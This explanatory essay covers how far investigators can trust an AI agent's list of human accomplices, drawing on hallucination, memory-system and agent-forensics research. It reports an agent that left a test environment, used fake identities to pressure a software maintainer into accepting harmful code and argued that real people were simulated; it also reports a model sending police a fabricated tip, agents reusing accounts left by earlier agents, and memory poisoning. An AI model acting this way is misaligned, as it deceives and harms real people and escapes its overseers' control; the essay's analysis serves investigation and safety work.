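# When an AI names its human accomplices: false names, evidential weight and corroboration

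## When an AI system names the people who helped it

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software by sending messages, running programs and opening accounts, sometimes for days without anyone monitoring it. Some things an agent might attempt require human help, such as approving an access request or carrying a disk out of a building. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay on bargaining with AI systems that secretly work against their developers, mentions that such a system could "influence employees, and collaborate with spies". If that happened and was discovered, investigators might have a copy of the system and could ask it who had helped. It would quite likely name people.

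An AI system names an accomplice when it states that a particular person knowingly helped it. A courier who delivers a box without knowing what it is for has helped the system but is not an accomplice. Naming someone is both a self-report, which is a model's statement about its own actions, reasons or internal states ("I had help with the password"), and an accusation against someone else ("and the help came from her"). Either part can be wrong while the other is right.

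So far, there is no public case of an AI system exposing a network of human helpers. The available evidence comes from experiments with models, incidents in 2026 in which researchers questioned models about their own conduct, and the long history of human accomplices who named others.

### What a copy contains

Investigators who say that they have "a copy" of an AI system may have any of several things, and the value of its answers as evidence depends on which. At a minimum, they have the weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. Ordinary use does not change the weights, even when one set serves thousands of conversations at once. Weights copied the day before an operation are therefore identical to weights copied the day after, unless somebody trained the model further in between. A model run from the weights alone can still talk fluently about accomplices, and it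 may have picked up the names of real employees from its training text, but it has no memory of the operation.

The same lack of memory affects deals made with an AI. A Redwood Research essay notes that an AI "by default will forget about the negotiation" after striking a deal, because its weights don't keep a record of it. The essay suggests either having the AI write a short summary of the outcome, which people then put at the start of its later prompts, or having the developer train the model on documents about the deal.

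While it works, a model can also draw on its context, which is the text of its instructions, the messages so far and the files it has opened. If investigators seize a copy with the context intact, it may still contain a helper's messages, which the model could quote. But a context can only grow so long. On long tasks, the software replaces it with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, so that the model can keep working. If the summary omits a helper's name or gets it wrong, the context no longer contains the correct name.

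Some agents also keep a memory store of notes or records that the system saves and reads back in later sessions. These are valuable to an investigator because they outlast the session, but the model often wrote them itself. A mistake recorded in March will still be there in June, with nothing to mark it as wrong.

A log doesn't depend on the model's recollection, because the surrounding software records each message and action. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (full records of what a model wrote and did) for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests, and in July 2026 it disclosed three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million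 transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So even an organisation with complete records can overlook an event if it doesn't open the right ones. A log also records only what passed through the software, so if somebody signed a message with a false name, the log contains the false name.

One question about each name on a list is whether it came from the weights, the context, the memory store, a log, or the questioner's own words.

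### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on a security exercise it had run 122 times with seven models. According to the report, in ten of the runs an agent strayed outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. Almost all of this came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it happened in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

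Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces parts of the technical report that show both invented accounts and a real person commenting on the code. The second invented account posed as another human who had reviewed the code and found it clean, and the first thanked it for its independent verification. Meanwhile, a real person publicly warned that the code was malware.

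AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. It found no resulting harm and cautions that the conditions were unlike ordinary use. The incident cannot show how often an agent would recruit people, and this agent recruited nobody. The maintainer and the other people it contacted were targets, not accomplices. The only willing cooperation in the report is between AI agents. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

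AISI's staff reconstructed all this from transcripts, first with automated scanning and then by expert reading, and worked with GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, to notify the users involved. If the transcripts had been lost and only the model and a one-page summary had survived, someone could still have asked the model which people it had worked with. Its answer would have had to draw on a maintainer who said no, a stranger who raised the alarm, and a reviewer who did not exist.

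### Lies and honest mistakes

A model can give a false name for several reasons, and they call for different responses. Suppose someone on a company's network team reset a password for an agent. If the copy's context shows who it was, and the model names a colleague to shield the helper, the model has lied. If the copy doesn't contain the helper's name and the model supplies one anyway, it has confabulated, which means it filled a gap in its knowledge with a false account, without intending to deceive. If the model names someone who only answered the agent's first e-mail, it has misattributed the reset by attaching a true detail to the wrong person. If the helper signed every message with a colleague's name and the model repeats that name, the model is honestly reporting what it read, and it was the helper who lied.

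People expect a false name to be a lie, and lies are in some ways easier to deal with. A liar has a motive, so an investigator can look for it or offer a better reason to tell the truth. A source that is sincere but mistaken has no motive to find and shows no guilty hesitation. If a system has no name to give, promising it better treatment cannot produce a real one, and may well produce an invented one. Sincere mistakes are therefore the main worry here, and models are prone to them because of how training teaches them to answer.

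It may be hard to tell whether a given answer is sincere. During the AISI incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated where this idea came from in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They had the software compact the original transcript into a summary, resumed the task from there in a simulated setting, and in separate trials asked the model directly about the maintainer. Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would leave the same file.

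Every invalid justification that Järviniemi and colleagues counted favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that made it acceptable to carry on. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain the pattern. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning", but they concede that their evidence consists largely of the model's own reasoning and answers, which nobody knows how to verify.

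This falls somewhere between a lie and an innocent error, and it closely resembles the situation an investigator would face. If a model leans towards whatever conclusion lets it finish its task, then a model asked to say who helped it could lean towards giving a name. The AISI experiments did not test this, and it may not happen. But they do show that a model can be wrong about whether a person exists and can defend the error at length. The answers also depended on the summary. On average, the researchers had to add about four pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider before Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds.

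A smaller incident from the same month is even harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model, in an automated test on randomly selected websites, sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. The tip named nobody. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. The model had seen no one, and the web page contained no description. Its instructions were to generate example tasks for web pages and perform them, so perhaps it was only filling in a form the way a member of the public might, but a police officer reading the tip could not tell that.

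### Four kinds of wrong name

It helps to sort wrong names by what stands behind them, because that decides which checks will catch them.

The simplest kind of false name is that of a person who does not exist. If a search of the staff records finds nobody by that name, the matter should end there. But an invented name made of a common first name and a common surname will often match a real person. That person is then wrongly implicated, and an investigator who treats the match as a success makes the harm worse.

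An AI system may also name a real person with no connection to the events, as models have already done in public. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group as its treasurer. Walters had never held that post, and the complaint contained no such accusation. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reviews this case and four others, and reports that Walters sued and lost, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. An investigator with a seized copy of an AI system and a deadline may be more willing to believe such an answer.

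A real contact who did not knowingly help is harder to deal with, because much of the model's account is true. The person did exchange messages with the agent or grant the access, perhaps believing that the request came from a manager. 蕃新聞 also describes the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, who said that ChatGPT had described him as convicted and jailed in a bribery scandal that he had in fact reported. The event and the person were right, but the role was wrong. The AISI incident has a sharper example. A member of the public who suspected the agent's code opened it inside an isolated environment to examine it, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. A bare list of events would show a person running the agent's code and the agent gaining access as a result. A reader would need more context to see that the person was investigating the agent.

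The fourth case is a false or borrowed identity, where someone or something did help the AI system but used an invented name or another person's. The helper may have made up a contractor who never worked at the company, or used the account of a colleague who was on holiday. Since the AISI incident, we also have to consider that the "colleague" may have been another AI agent using an account that an earlier agent had left behind. A borrowed identity is probably the most dangerous of the four cases for the person named, because the help was real, the dates fit, and the company's own records point to the owner of the account.

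Checking the logs will usually clear the person with no connection, because there is nothing to find. For the unwitting contact and the owner of a borrowed account, the same check turns up messages and logins. These can look like corroboration, meaning evidence from a source independent of the AI that links the named person to the act. But they establish only that there was contact or that the account was used, not whether the person knew about the act or was the one using the account.

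### Twelve names at one company

In a hypothetical case, a company discovers that an AI agent has been working against its interests inside systems that about 2,000 employees and contractors can access. The company also finds that people must have helped, because somebody approved requests that should have failed and somebody moved equipment. Investigators estimate from the times and places of these acts, without asking any AI, that roughly four people helped, but they cannot tell who.

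Then they obtain a copy of the agent and ask it who its helpers were. It names twelve people, with a sentence or two about what each did.

The twelve might include all of the real helpers, or one, or none. Some of the sentences beside the names may describe things that really happened. That would show that the copy has some information about the operation, but not that the name beside each sentence is the right one. If the investigators' estimate of four helpers is about right, then about eight of the twelve people did not help, and perhaps more. All twelve may be at work in the morning, and the list does not distinguish the helpers from the others.

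## Why language models produce wrong names

Because of how language models write, even a copy of the agent with no memory of the operation can answer when asked who helped it, and its answer may include a full name, a job title and a motive.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text in its context and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the text so far is "The person who reset the password for me was". In ordinary writing, a name usually follows words like these, so names get much of the probability. "Daniel" might get 3%, "Sarah" 2%, and thousands of other tokens smaller shares. This process has no step where the model looks up the reset in a record and finds nothing. The probabilities add up to 100% even if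 the model's weights contain no information about the reset, and the software always picks a token. "I don't know" is likely to appear only if training has made it more probable than the names.

Once the model has written "Daniel", the name is part of the context for what it generates next. It then generates a surname that goes with Daniel, a job that involves resetting passwords, and a reason someone in that job might have helped. Each detail fits the earlier ones, so an invented accomplice has a coherent story. If the agent saves that story to its memory store, a later session will read it as a record of what happened.

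Models do recall real facts from their weights, and researchers know roughly how. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced the process in two small models, using questions about players, films, cities and songs. Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one place in the text to another, first gather the pieces of a name onto its last token. Later heads pick out facts the model associates with the name and carry them to the place where the answer will appear. When the name is unfamiliar, those heads have little to carry, but the model still has to write something.

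### Facts that follow no pattern

Researchers call a plausible false statement of this kind a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucinations statistically, starting with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. It compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting ready-made statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that wrote only valid statements could also sort them, by accepting any statement to which it gave a high enough probability. So a model that can't sort well can't write reliably either. Kalai and colleagues prove that when half the statements to be sorted are valid, the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting. A model that missorts 10% of them will get at least about 20% wrong when it writes. The exact bound is slightly lower,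 but the difference is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text.

A model easily learns to recognise misspellings such as "Greatings" because it sees the correct spelling so often. Birthdays are harder. You can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, and the 364 wrong dates look just as plausible as the right one. The model can only memorise birthdays, and it may not have seen each one often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

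"Who reset the password on 4 March?" is like a birthday question. Nothing about the reset determines the name, and in a company with 2,000 employees and contractors, 1,999 of the possible names are wrong. The password question is harder in one respect, because even a rare birthday appears in the training text at least once. The agent's helpers acted after training had ended, so their part in the operation is not in that text.

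But a wrong name from the weights may be outdated rather than invented. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training text or the context. By that definition, a model trained in 2023 that gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but isn't hallucinating. A copy of the agent that names the head of network operations from a two-year-old staff page would make the same kind of mistake. The person is real and did hold the job, so a quick check of old records would seem to support the name.

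### Why "I don't know" loses

None of this forces a finished model to invent names. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to teach them this kind of restraint. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage it. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

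Suppose the agent's context links the password reset to a team of ten people but gives no evidence about which of them was responsible. Any name the model gives has a 10% chance of being right. The table below shows the average score for giving a name when a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses zero, one or nine points. It also shows two cases in which the model has better evidence.

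| Chance that the name is right | Wrong answer costs 0 | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If a test gives one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and no penalty for errors, naming someone always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even with one chance in ten of being right. If the test deducts one point for an error, naming someone raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If it deducts nine points, the chance has to be above 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a test should state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, so that guessing below the threshold lowers the expected score. Accusing a colleague of a crime surely calls for a higher threshold than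 answering a trivia question, but a model trained mostly on quizzes has had little practice in applying a higher threshold.

An open-ended question such as "Who helped you?" gives a model even more reason to guess. If a scorer gives a point for each real helper named and deducts nothing for wrong names, the model can get the highest possible score by listing everyone on staff.

The effect on real models can be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain account of the same research, compares two of the company's older models on a test of short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The second, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer 52%. A scoreboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher. OpenAI concedes that tests do not themselves cause hallucinations.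 Developers decide what to reward in training, and the argument does not show how much of the guessing comes from their wish to do well on scoreboards.

### A signal for unfamiliar names

Models have some internal information about whether they know something. Ferrando and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from 2024. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones. The feature for unknown names responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

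To test whether these features affected the answers, the researchers changed their strength while the model was running, a technique called steering. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar things, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the feature, refusals fell sharply. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. When the researchers strengthened the known-name feature, it made up an answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model.

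These models are old and small, but later research has similar findings. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that a model declined to answer by default and that features for familiar names switched the refusal off. The model could hallucinate when a name switched it off by mistake. On this account, a half-familiar name is riskier than a strange one, because it can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model has no facts about the person.

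Itai and colleagues studied two small models and compared three reasons for declining to answer: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant words and measured the average difference in the model's internal activity. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. In one example, they asked who played Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in a real film. The model did not recall any such character. After the researchers weakened its tendency to refuse *harmful* requests, it replied that she was played by Emily Lacey, an invented actress.

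Investigators could easily do something similar by accident if the original agent refuses to discuss a crime and they ask an engineer for a version with weakened safety refusals. If the two kinds of refusal overlap in the agent as they did in the small models, that version will also be more likely to invent a helper. Itai and colleagues measured a modest overlap, with a similarity of 0.19, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They did not test large models, so this is only a reason for caution.

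The experiments also differ from the investigators' situation because each question they used contained a name, and the signal responded to that name. A question like "Who helped you?" contains no name, so the model has to supply one itself, and by then it is already answering. Neither team tested questions of this kind, but the safeguard may well be weakest for them.

### The person who fits the part

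A model can only supply a real name it knows, and most employees' names are probably not in its weights in any useful sense. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people and things. They counted a name as recognised only if the model gave a specific true fact that the question hadn't supplied. On average, the models recognised working researchers 40% of the time, but recognised people listed as authors on GPT-5's system card, a safety document with many contributors, 9% of the time. The models recognised people mainly because their names were attached to a well-known piece of work, such as a method or a prize-winning paper.

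An agent answering from its weights alone will therefore have information about only a few of the company's 2,000 people, perhaps the founder and an engineer who wrote a popular tool. Asking the agent whether it really knows them may not help much. When Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognised better, the answers followed how well known each name was to models in general, and were almost unrelated to the information that the particular model had been able to give about the people.

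In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model choosing among names it knows picks the most famous one. They used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that suited both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but say that the person did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but a model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not", because special relativity is so closely tied to him.

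Four model families, each tested with less and more reasoning, got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong when they saw only the two names and the description. Lack of knowledge explained only part of this. When the researchers asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. More reasoning cut its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but barely lowered GPT-5.2's error rate and slightly raised Gemini's.

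Fame was a poor explanation for the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, for example, got 8.2% of them wrong, against 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues interpret this behaviour as the models following associations between a person and a particular role, award, institution or field, though they could not inspect the training text or the models' internal workings. The models also had to choose between two names, so the study is weak evidence about names invented from nothing.

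Even so, it suggests which innocent people are most at risk. If a model associates people with roles, asking who reset a password will tend to bring up the network administrator, and asking who moved a server will tend to bring up the facilities manager. The wrong name may belong to the person who best fits the role. Facts that should clear someone are often negative, such as "she was on leave that week" or "he had no access to that building", and a strong association can override such facts. An investigator is likely to have thought of the network administrator already, for the same reason, so hearing that name from the agent feels like confirmation, even though both may only have matched a job to an act.

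Models make far fewer errors when the relevant facts are in their context. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the context, six of the eight model settings made no errors and the worst got 3.4% wrong. A copy with records in its context should therefore do much better than one relying on its weights alone, at least where the records are true and cover the act in question. Without such records, errors are hard to spot. In a test on one small model, measuring how much its repeated answers varied distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

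### Three people whom chatbots accused

In three public cases, language models falsely accused real people. Nobody has published a trace of what happened inside the models, so any explanation of the mechanism has to be inferred from their answers.

Martin Bernklau had spent years reporting on criminal trials around Tübingen in Germany. In 2024 he typed his name into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, which described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler of widows. He had covered cases like these, so his byline was on many articles about terrible crimes. Copilot connected his name with the crimes but presented him as the perpetrator instead of the reporter. Copilot can search the web, so the articles may have been in its context as well as in its training text.

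Someone at a company can be in the same position as Bernklaus. The analyst who investigates a suspicious login signs the report on it, and her name may appear beside the incident more often than anyone else's. A model that associates names with incidents without preserving the difference between writing about an incident and causing it will name her first. This is misattribution, and it can happen even when every document the model has seen is accurate.

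Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years. He had never been accused of any crime. According to the privacy group noyb, which filed a complaint on his behalf in 2025, the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

It is unclear where the true details came from. They may have been in the training text, or some may have been lucky guesses. The model seems to have filled in the rest with details typical of a news story. News reports that give an ordinary person's full name are often about a crime or an accident, so asking about an unknown man as if he were notable may lead the model towards that kind of report. Twenty-one years is also the longest ordinary fixed sentence in Norway, which is what a reader would expect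 for a double murder. The answer's tone was the same for the true details and the false ones. An investigator who checked the details about Holmen's home town and children would have found them correct, and might then have been too ready to believe the claim about the murders.

A journalist pasted parts of a real complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not open links. When he tried again, it produced a false summary that placed the radio host Mark Walters in a lawsuit about embezzlement. The real suit was a gun-rights group's challenge to the attorney general of Washington state. The invented one kept the group and its founder but alleged fraud, which requires someone to accuse. Walters presented a radio programme about gun rights, so he had a connection to the subject, but it is unknown why the model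 produced his name rather than that of anyone else in the field.

On the same day, the same model was reliable about text it had but not about text it lacked. Its first response to the link was the correct one. If a model says "I have no record of who helped me" and an investigator asks again, the model may replace a true answer with a name.

### How often current models guess

Models have improved since these incidents, though unevenly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, regularly measures how often they guess when asked factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. By this formula, the OpenAI figures above give a rate of 99% for o4-mini (75 out of 76) and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 out of 78).

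In October 2026, the lowest rates on the current version of the test were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 51% came from an earlier version of the test, so it is not directly comparable with the October rates. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, second for factual accuracy behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but accuracy is a different measure from the rates above.

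A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. In October the most accurate model on the test was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, which implies about 22% wrong answers and a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply about 59% correct answers and 5% wrong ones. Although Claude Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for a quiz team, Gemini 4 Carbon's lower rate of wrong answers makes it better suited to drawing up a list of suspects.

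These rates leave out every question the model got right, so a rate of 51% doesn't mean that 51% of a model's answers are wrong, and none of the rates gives the share of false names on an agent's list. To estimate the number of false names from such a rate, investigators would need to know how many of the helpers the agent could correctly identify, and they are questioning the agent because they don't know that.

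The questions are also of a different kind. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes the 6,000 questions in an earlier version of the test as drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources in six broad fields. Each has an answer, which is a published fact. "Who helped you?" concerns unpublished events, can be answered with a list of any length, and may have no true answer if the agent worked alone on that part of the operation. The agent may also be reading names from its context instead of recalling them from its weights, so a model with a rate of 4% could repeat a dozen false names from a forged message, and one with a rate of 51% could copy four real ones from a log.

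## Finding where each name came from

Before investigators ask whether any of the twelve people helped, they need to trace each name's provenance, meaning how the model could have learned it. A copy may sound equally confident about a name that the agent read in a message on the day of the act and a name that merely suits the job, so investigators can't tell them apart by the wording of the answer.

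Each entry on the list links a person to an act. The name may come from a staff directory and the act from a log, with no record connecting the two until the model put them in one sentence. Investigators therefore need to find where the name and the act first appear together, and where each first appears alone.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, separates the material that influenced an output from the material that supports it. A false note in the memory store may be the only reason an agent names someone, but the note is not evidence against that person. Even a genuine source may mislead. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to manage the memory of groups of agents, gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that can still be traced to its source after the customer has cancelled the booking.

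### Original logs

Logs are the best source for a name, but how much they record depends on the agent. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs commands on its owner's computer and exchanges messages through services such as WhatsApp. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies to see which files had changed. The richest source was the session transcripts, which contained the messages, the model's reasoning and its tool use. Other files held login details for the messaging services, uploaded pictures and voice notes, older versions of the settings, scheduled tasks, and work the agent had passed to temporary subagents.

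Investigators should copy all of this before anyone restarts the agent. Most of OpenClaw's files are in one hidden folder, but its runtime logs go to a separate temporary folder and may not last. Gruber and Hilgert point out that identical inputs can leave different traces, so rerunning the agent is a poor way to replace lost files.

A search for "Anna Keller" will miss a message signed "AK", so the search should include first names, initials, nicknames, e-mail addresses and account names. It should also cover acts, such as the password reset, without any name attached. A search for only the twelve names will find only material about those twelve people, and the person who reset the password may not be one of them.

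The most likely error in a log is a false name typed by the sender. The log could also have been altered. An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its transcripts may be able to edit them, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting of records built to reveal tampering. If a second copy exists, for example on a mail server, investigators should compare the two.

### The live context

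If the copy still has its context, investigators should save the exact text before they ask anything, and then question duplicates. Each question lengthens the context, and enough of them will trigger compaction, which could delete the message investigators need.

Investigators should find the first mention of each name in the saved text and work out who wrote it. The same context can contain a helper's message, a staff list and the agent's own guess from an hour earlier, and the guess is no more credible for being there.

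A model can also misread a context that is complete and accurate. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluWorld*, using settings where software tracks the true state and can mark every answer. In the most realistic setting, models read long records of an agent working on software tasks and answered 529 questions, which the researchers had filtered to keep only hard ones. The memory questions required the model to follow a value through several changes, and a typical mistake was to give an outdated value. GPT-5.5, the best performer, got 2.8% of these wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 10.2% wrong. Both models have since been succeeded by newer ones, but neither was weak when tested.

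Both models did much worse when the record did not contain the answer. On questions that tested whether a model would admit it could not tell, GPT-5.5 was wrong 23% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 39% of the time. A copy would face this kind of question if its context linked the password reset to a team but not to anyone in it.

Another setting was a simulated grid of rooms and objects. When the models saw the rooms as diagrams made of text characters, they could still tell which objects had been present but lost track of which object had which property. An AI that named the right accomplices but matched them to the wrong acts would be making the same kind of mistake. The models also tended to believe written notices over what they had observed directly, which is worrying in an agent that reads its own notes. Even an accurate notice board could increase errors. On one level, Claude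 Opus 4.6 got 42% of the questions wrong with an accurate board present and 28% without it.

### The memory store

A typical memory system handles notes in three steps: extraction, updating and retrieval. After a conversation, a model extracts facts that seem worth keeping and writes each one as a short note. If later information conflicts with a note, the system should update the note by changing or replacing it. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the notes that seem most relevant and puts them in the model's context. The model then reads notes about a conversation, often without the conversation itself.

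A name can go wrong at any of these steps. In an example from *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an assistant congratulates a user and wrongly recalls that her friends Linda and Mark supported her. The user corrects it by referring to "my friends Linda and Joseph", but the memory system still stores Mark. An investigator who had only the stored note would look for Mark, but the transcript would quickly reveal the error.

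*HaluMem* tests each step separately to show which one caused a wrong answer. The researchers used language models to invent 20 users with changing jobs, health, tastes and friendships, and to write their conversations with an assistant, about 30,000 rounds in all. They labelled nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system ought to handle and wrote 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked more than half of the sessions and judged about 96% of the items correct. A second version adds irrelevant conversation until each user's history reaches about a million tokens. The table gives the results for the shorter version, in per cent. Zep has no function for listing its notes from a session, so the researchers could not score its extraction.

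| Memory system | Facts captured | Stored notes that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 53.0 |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 54.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 35.3 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 | 55.5 |

MemOS did best overall, though several of the people who wrote the benchmark also built MemOS. No system got above 62% in the second column of figures, which matters more here than MemOS's lead. Even in the better systems, roughly two notes in five were wrong or unsupported. When an update failed, the system had nearly always left it out; it made a wrong change in about 1% of cases or fewer. So if somebody corrected a name in April, the store may still hold the March version.

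The researchers also had the assistant mention false details that the user neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS, which captured the most true facts, kept out only 45% of these details, and 29% in the longer version of the benchmark. Memobase kept out 81% but captured few facts of any kind. The nearest thing in the benchmark to "who helped whom" was facts about relationships. MemOS handled 62% of these correctly, and the other systems between 7% and 39%.

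Each of these conversations had one human, while an agent with accomplices would correspond with many people. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) generated workplace chats with many participants and asked questions whose answers often depended on who had said what. The best memory system answered 46% correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that a basic search system failed, so low scores were partly built in and the comparison between methods is more useful. A plain keyword search of the original messages reached 43% and beat four of the five memory systems. Those systems had lost information about who was speaking and to whom when they turned messages into facts. Investigators should therefore search the original messages before they read the agent's notes about them.

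Investigators should preserve the note files, the database behind them, any deleted or earlier versions, and the dates. The note store should be read-only during questioning, or the agent may save the interviewer's suggestions as new notes. Investigators then need to match each note that contains a name to a message. A note with no match may still be true, but nothing shows that it is more than the model's own guess.

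### Notes that agree with each other

Several notes that name the same person may all repeat a single mistake, even though they look like stronger evidence than one note. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied agents that write themselves a note after each failed attempt at a task and read it before the next one. Most of their evidence comes from a simulated household in which an agent finds, heats, cleans and moves objects. They identified 16 environments where the agent was stuck, meaning that at least half of its notes after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from these environments named the right object, although the software restated the task at the start of every attempt. In one environment, the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

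Dixit and colleagues then replaced the agent's own diagnosis of what had gone wrong with a program that searched the log for actions that had failed or that the agent had kept repeating. The program showed these actions to the agent before it wrote its next note. After this change, 134 of 156 notes (86%) named the right object. The new prompt also repeated the task beside the failures, which may explain part of the improvement. Better notes did not make the agent much more capable, and it completed only three of the 16 tasks.

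The main runs used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. With GPT-4o mini, which is newer but also dated, all 142 notes named the right object without help from the log. The model made other errors, such as issuing parts of its plan as if they were commands. A current agent would probably not mistake a mug for a tomato 14 times. But any agent that reads its own notes can copy an early error into later ones, so 14 notes naming one helper could all be copied from the first. Investigators should count them as one piece of evidence unless they are based on separate messages.

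Somebody may also have planted a false note in the agent's memory, for instance to shift the blame to a colleague. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) planted false statements in an agent's memory before it took multiple-choice tests. The false statements changed 82 of 1,064 answers, or about 8%. GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed its answers, while a small open model changed up to 34% of them in one subject.

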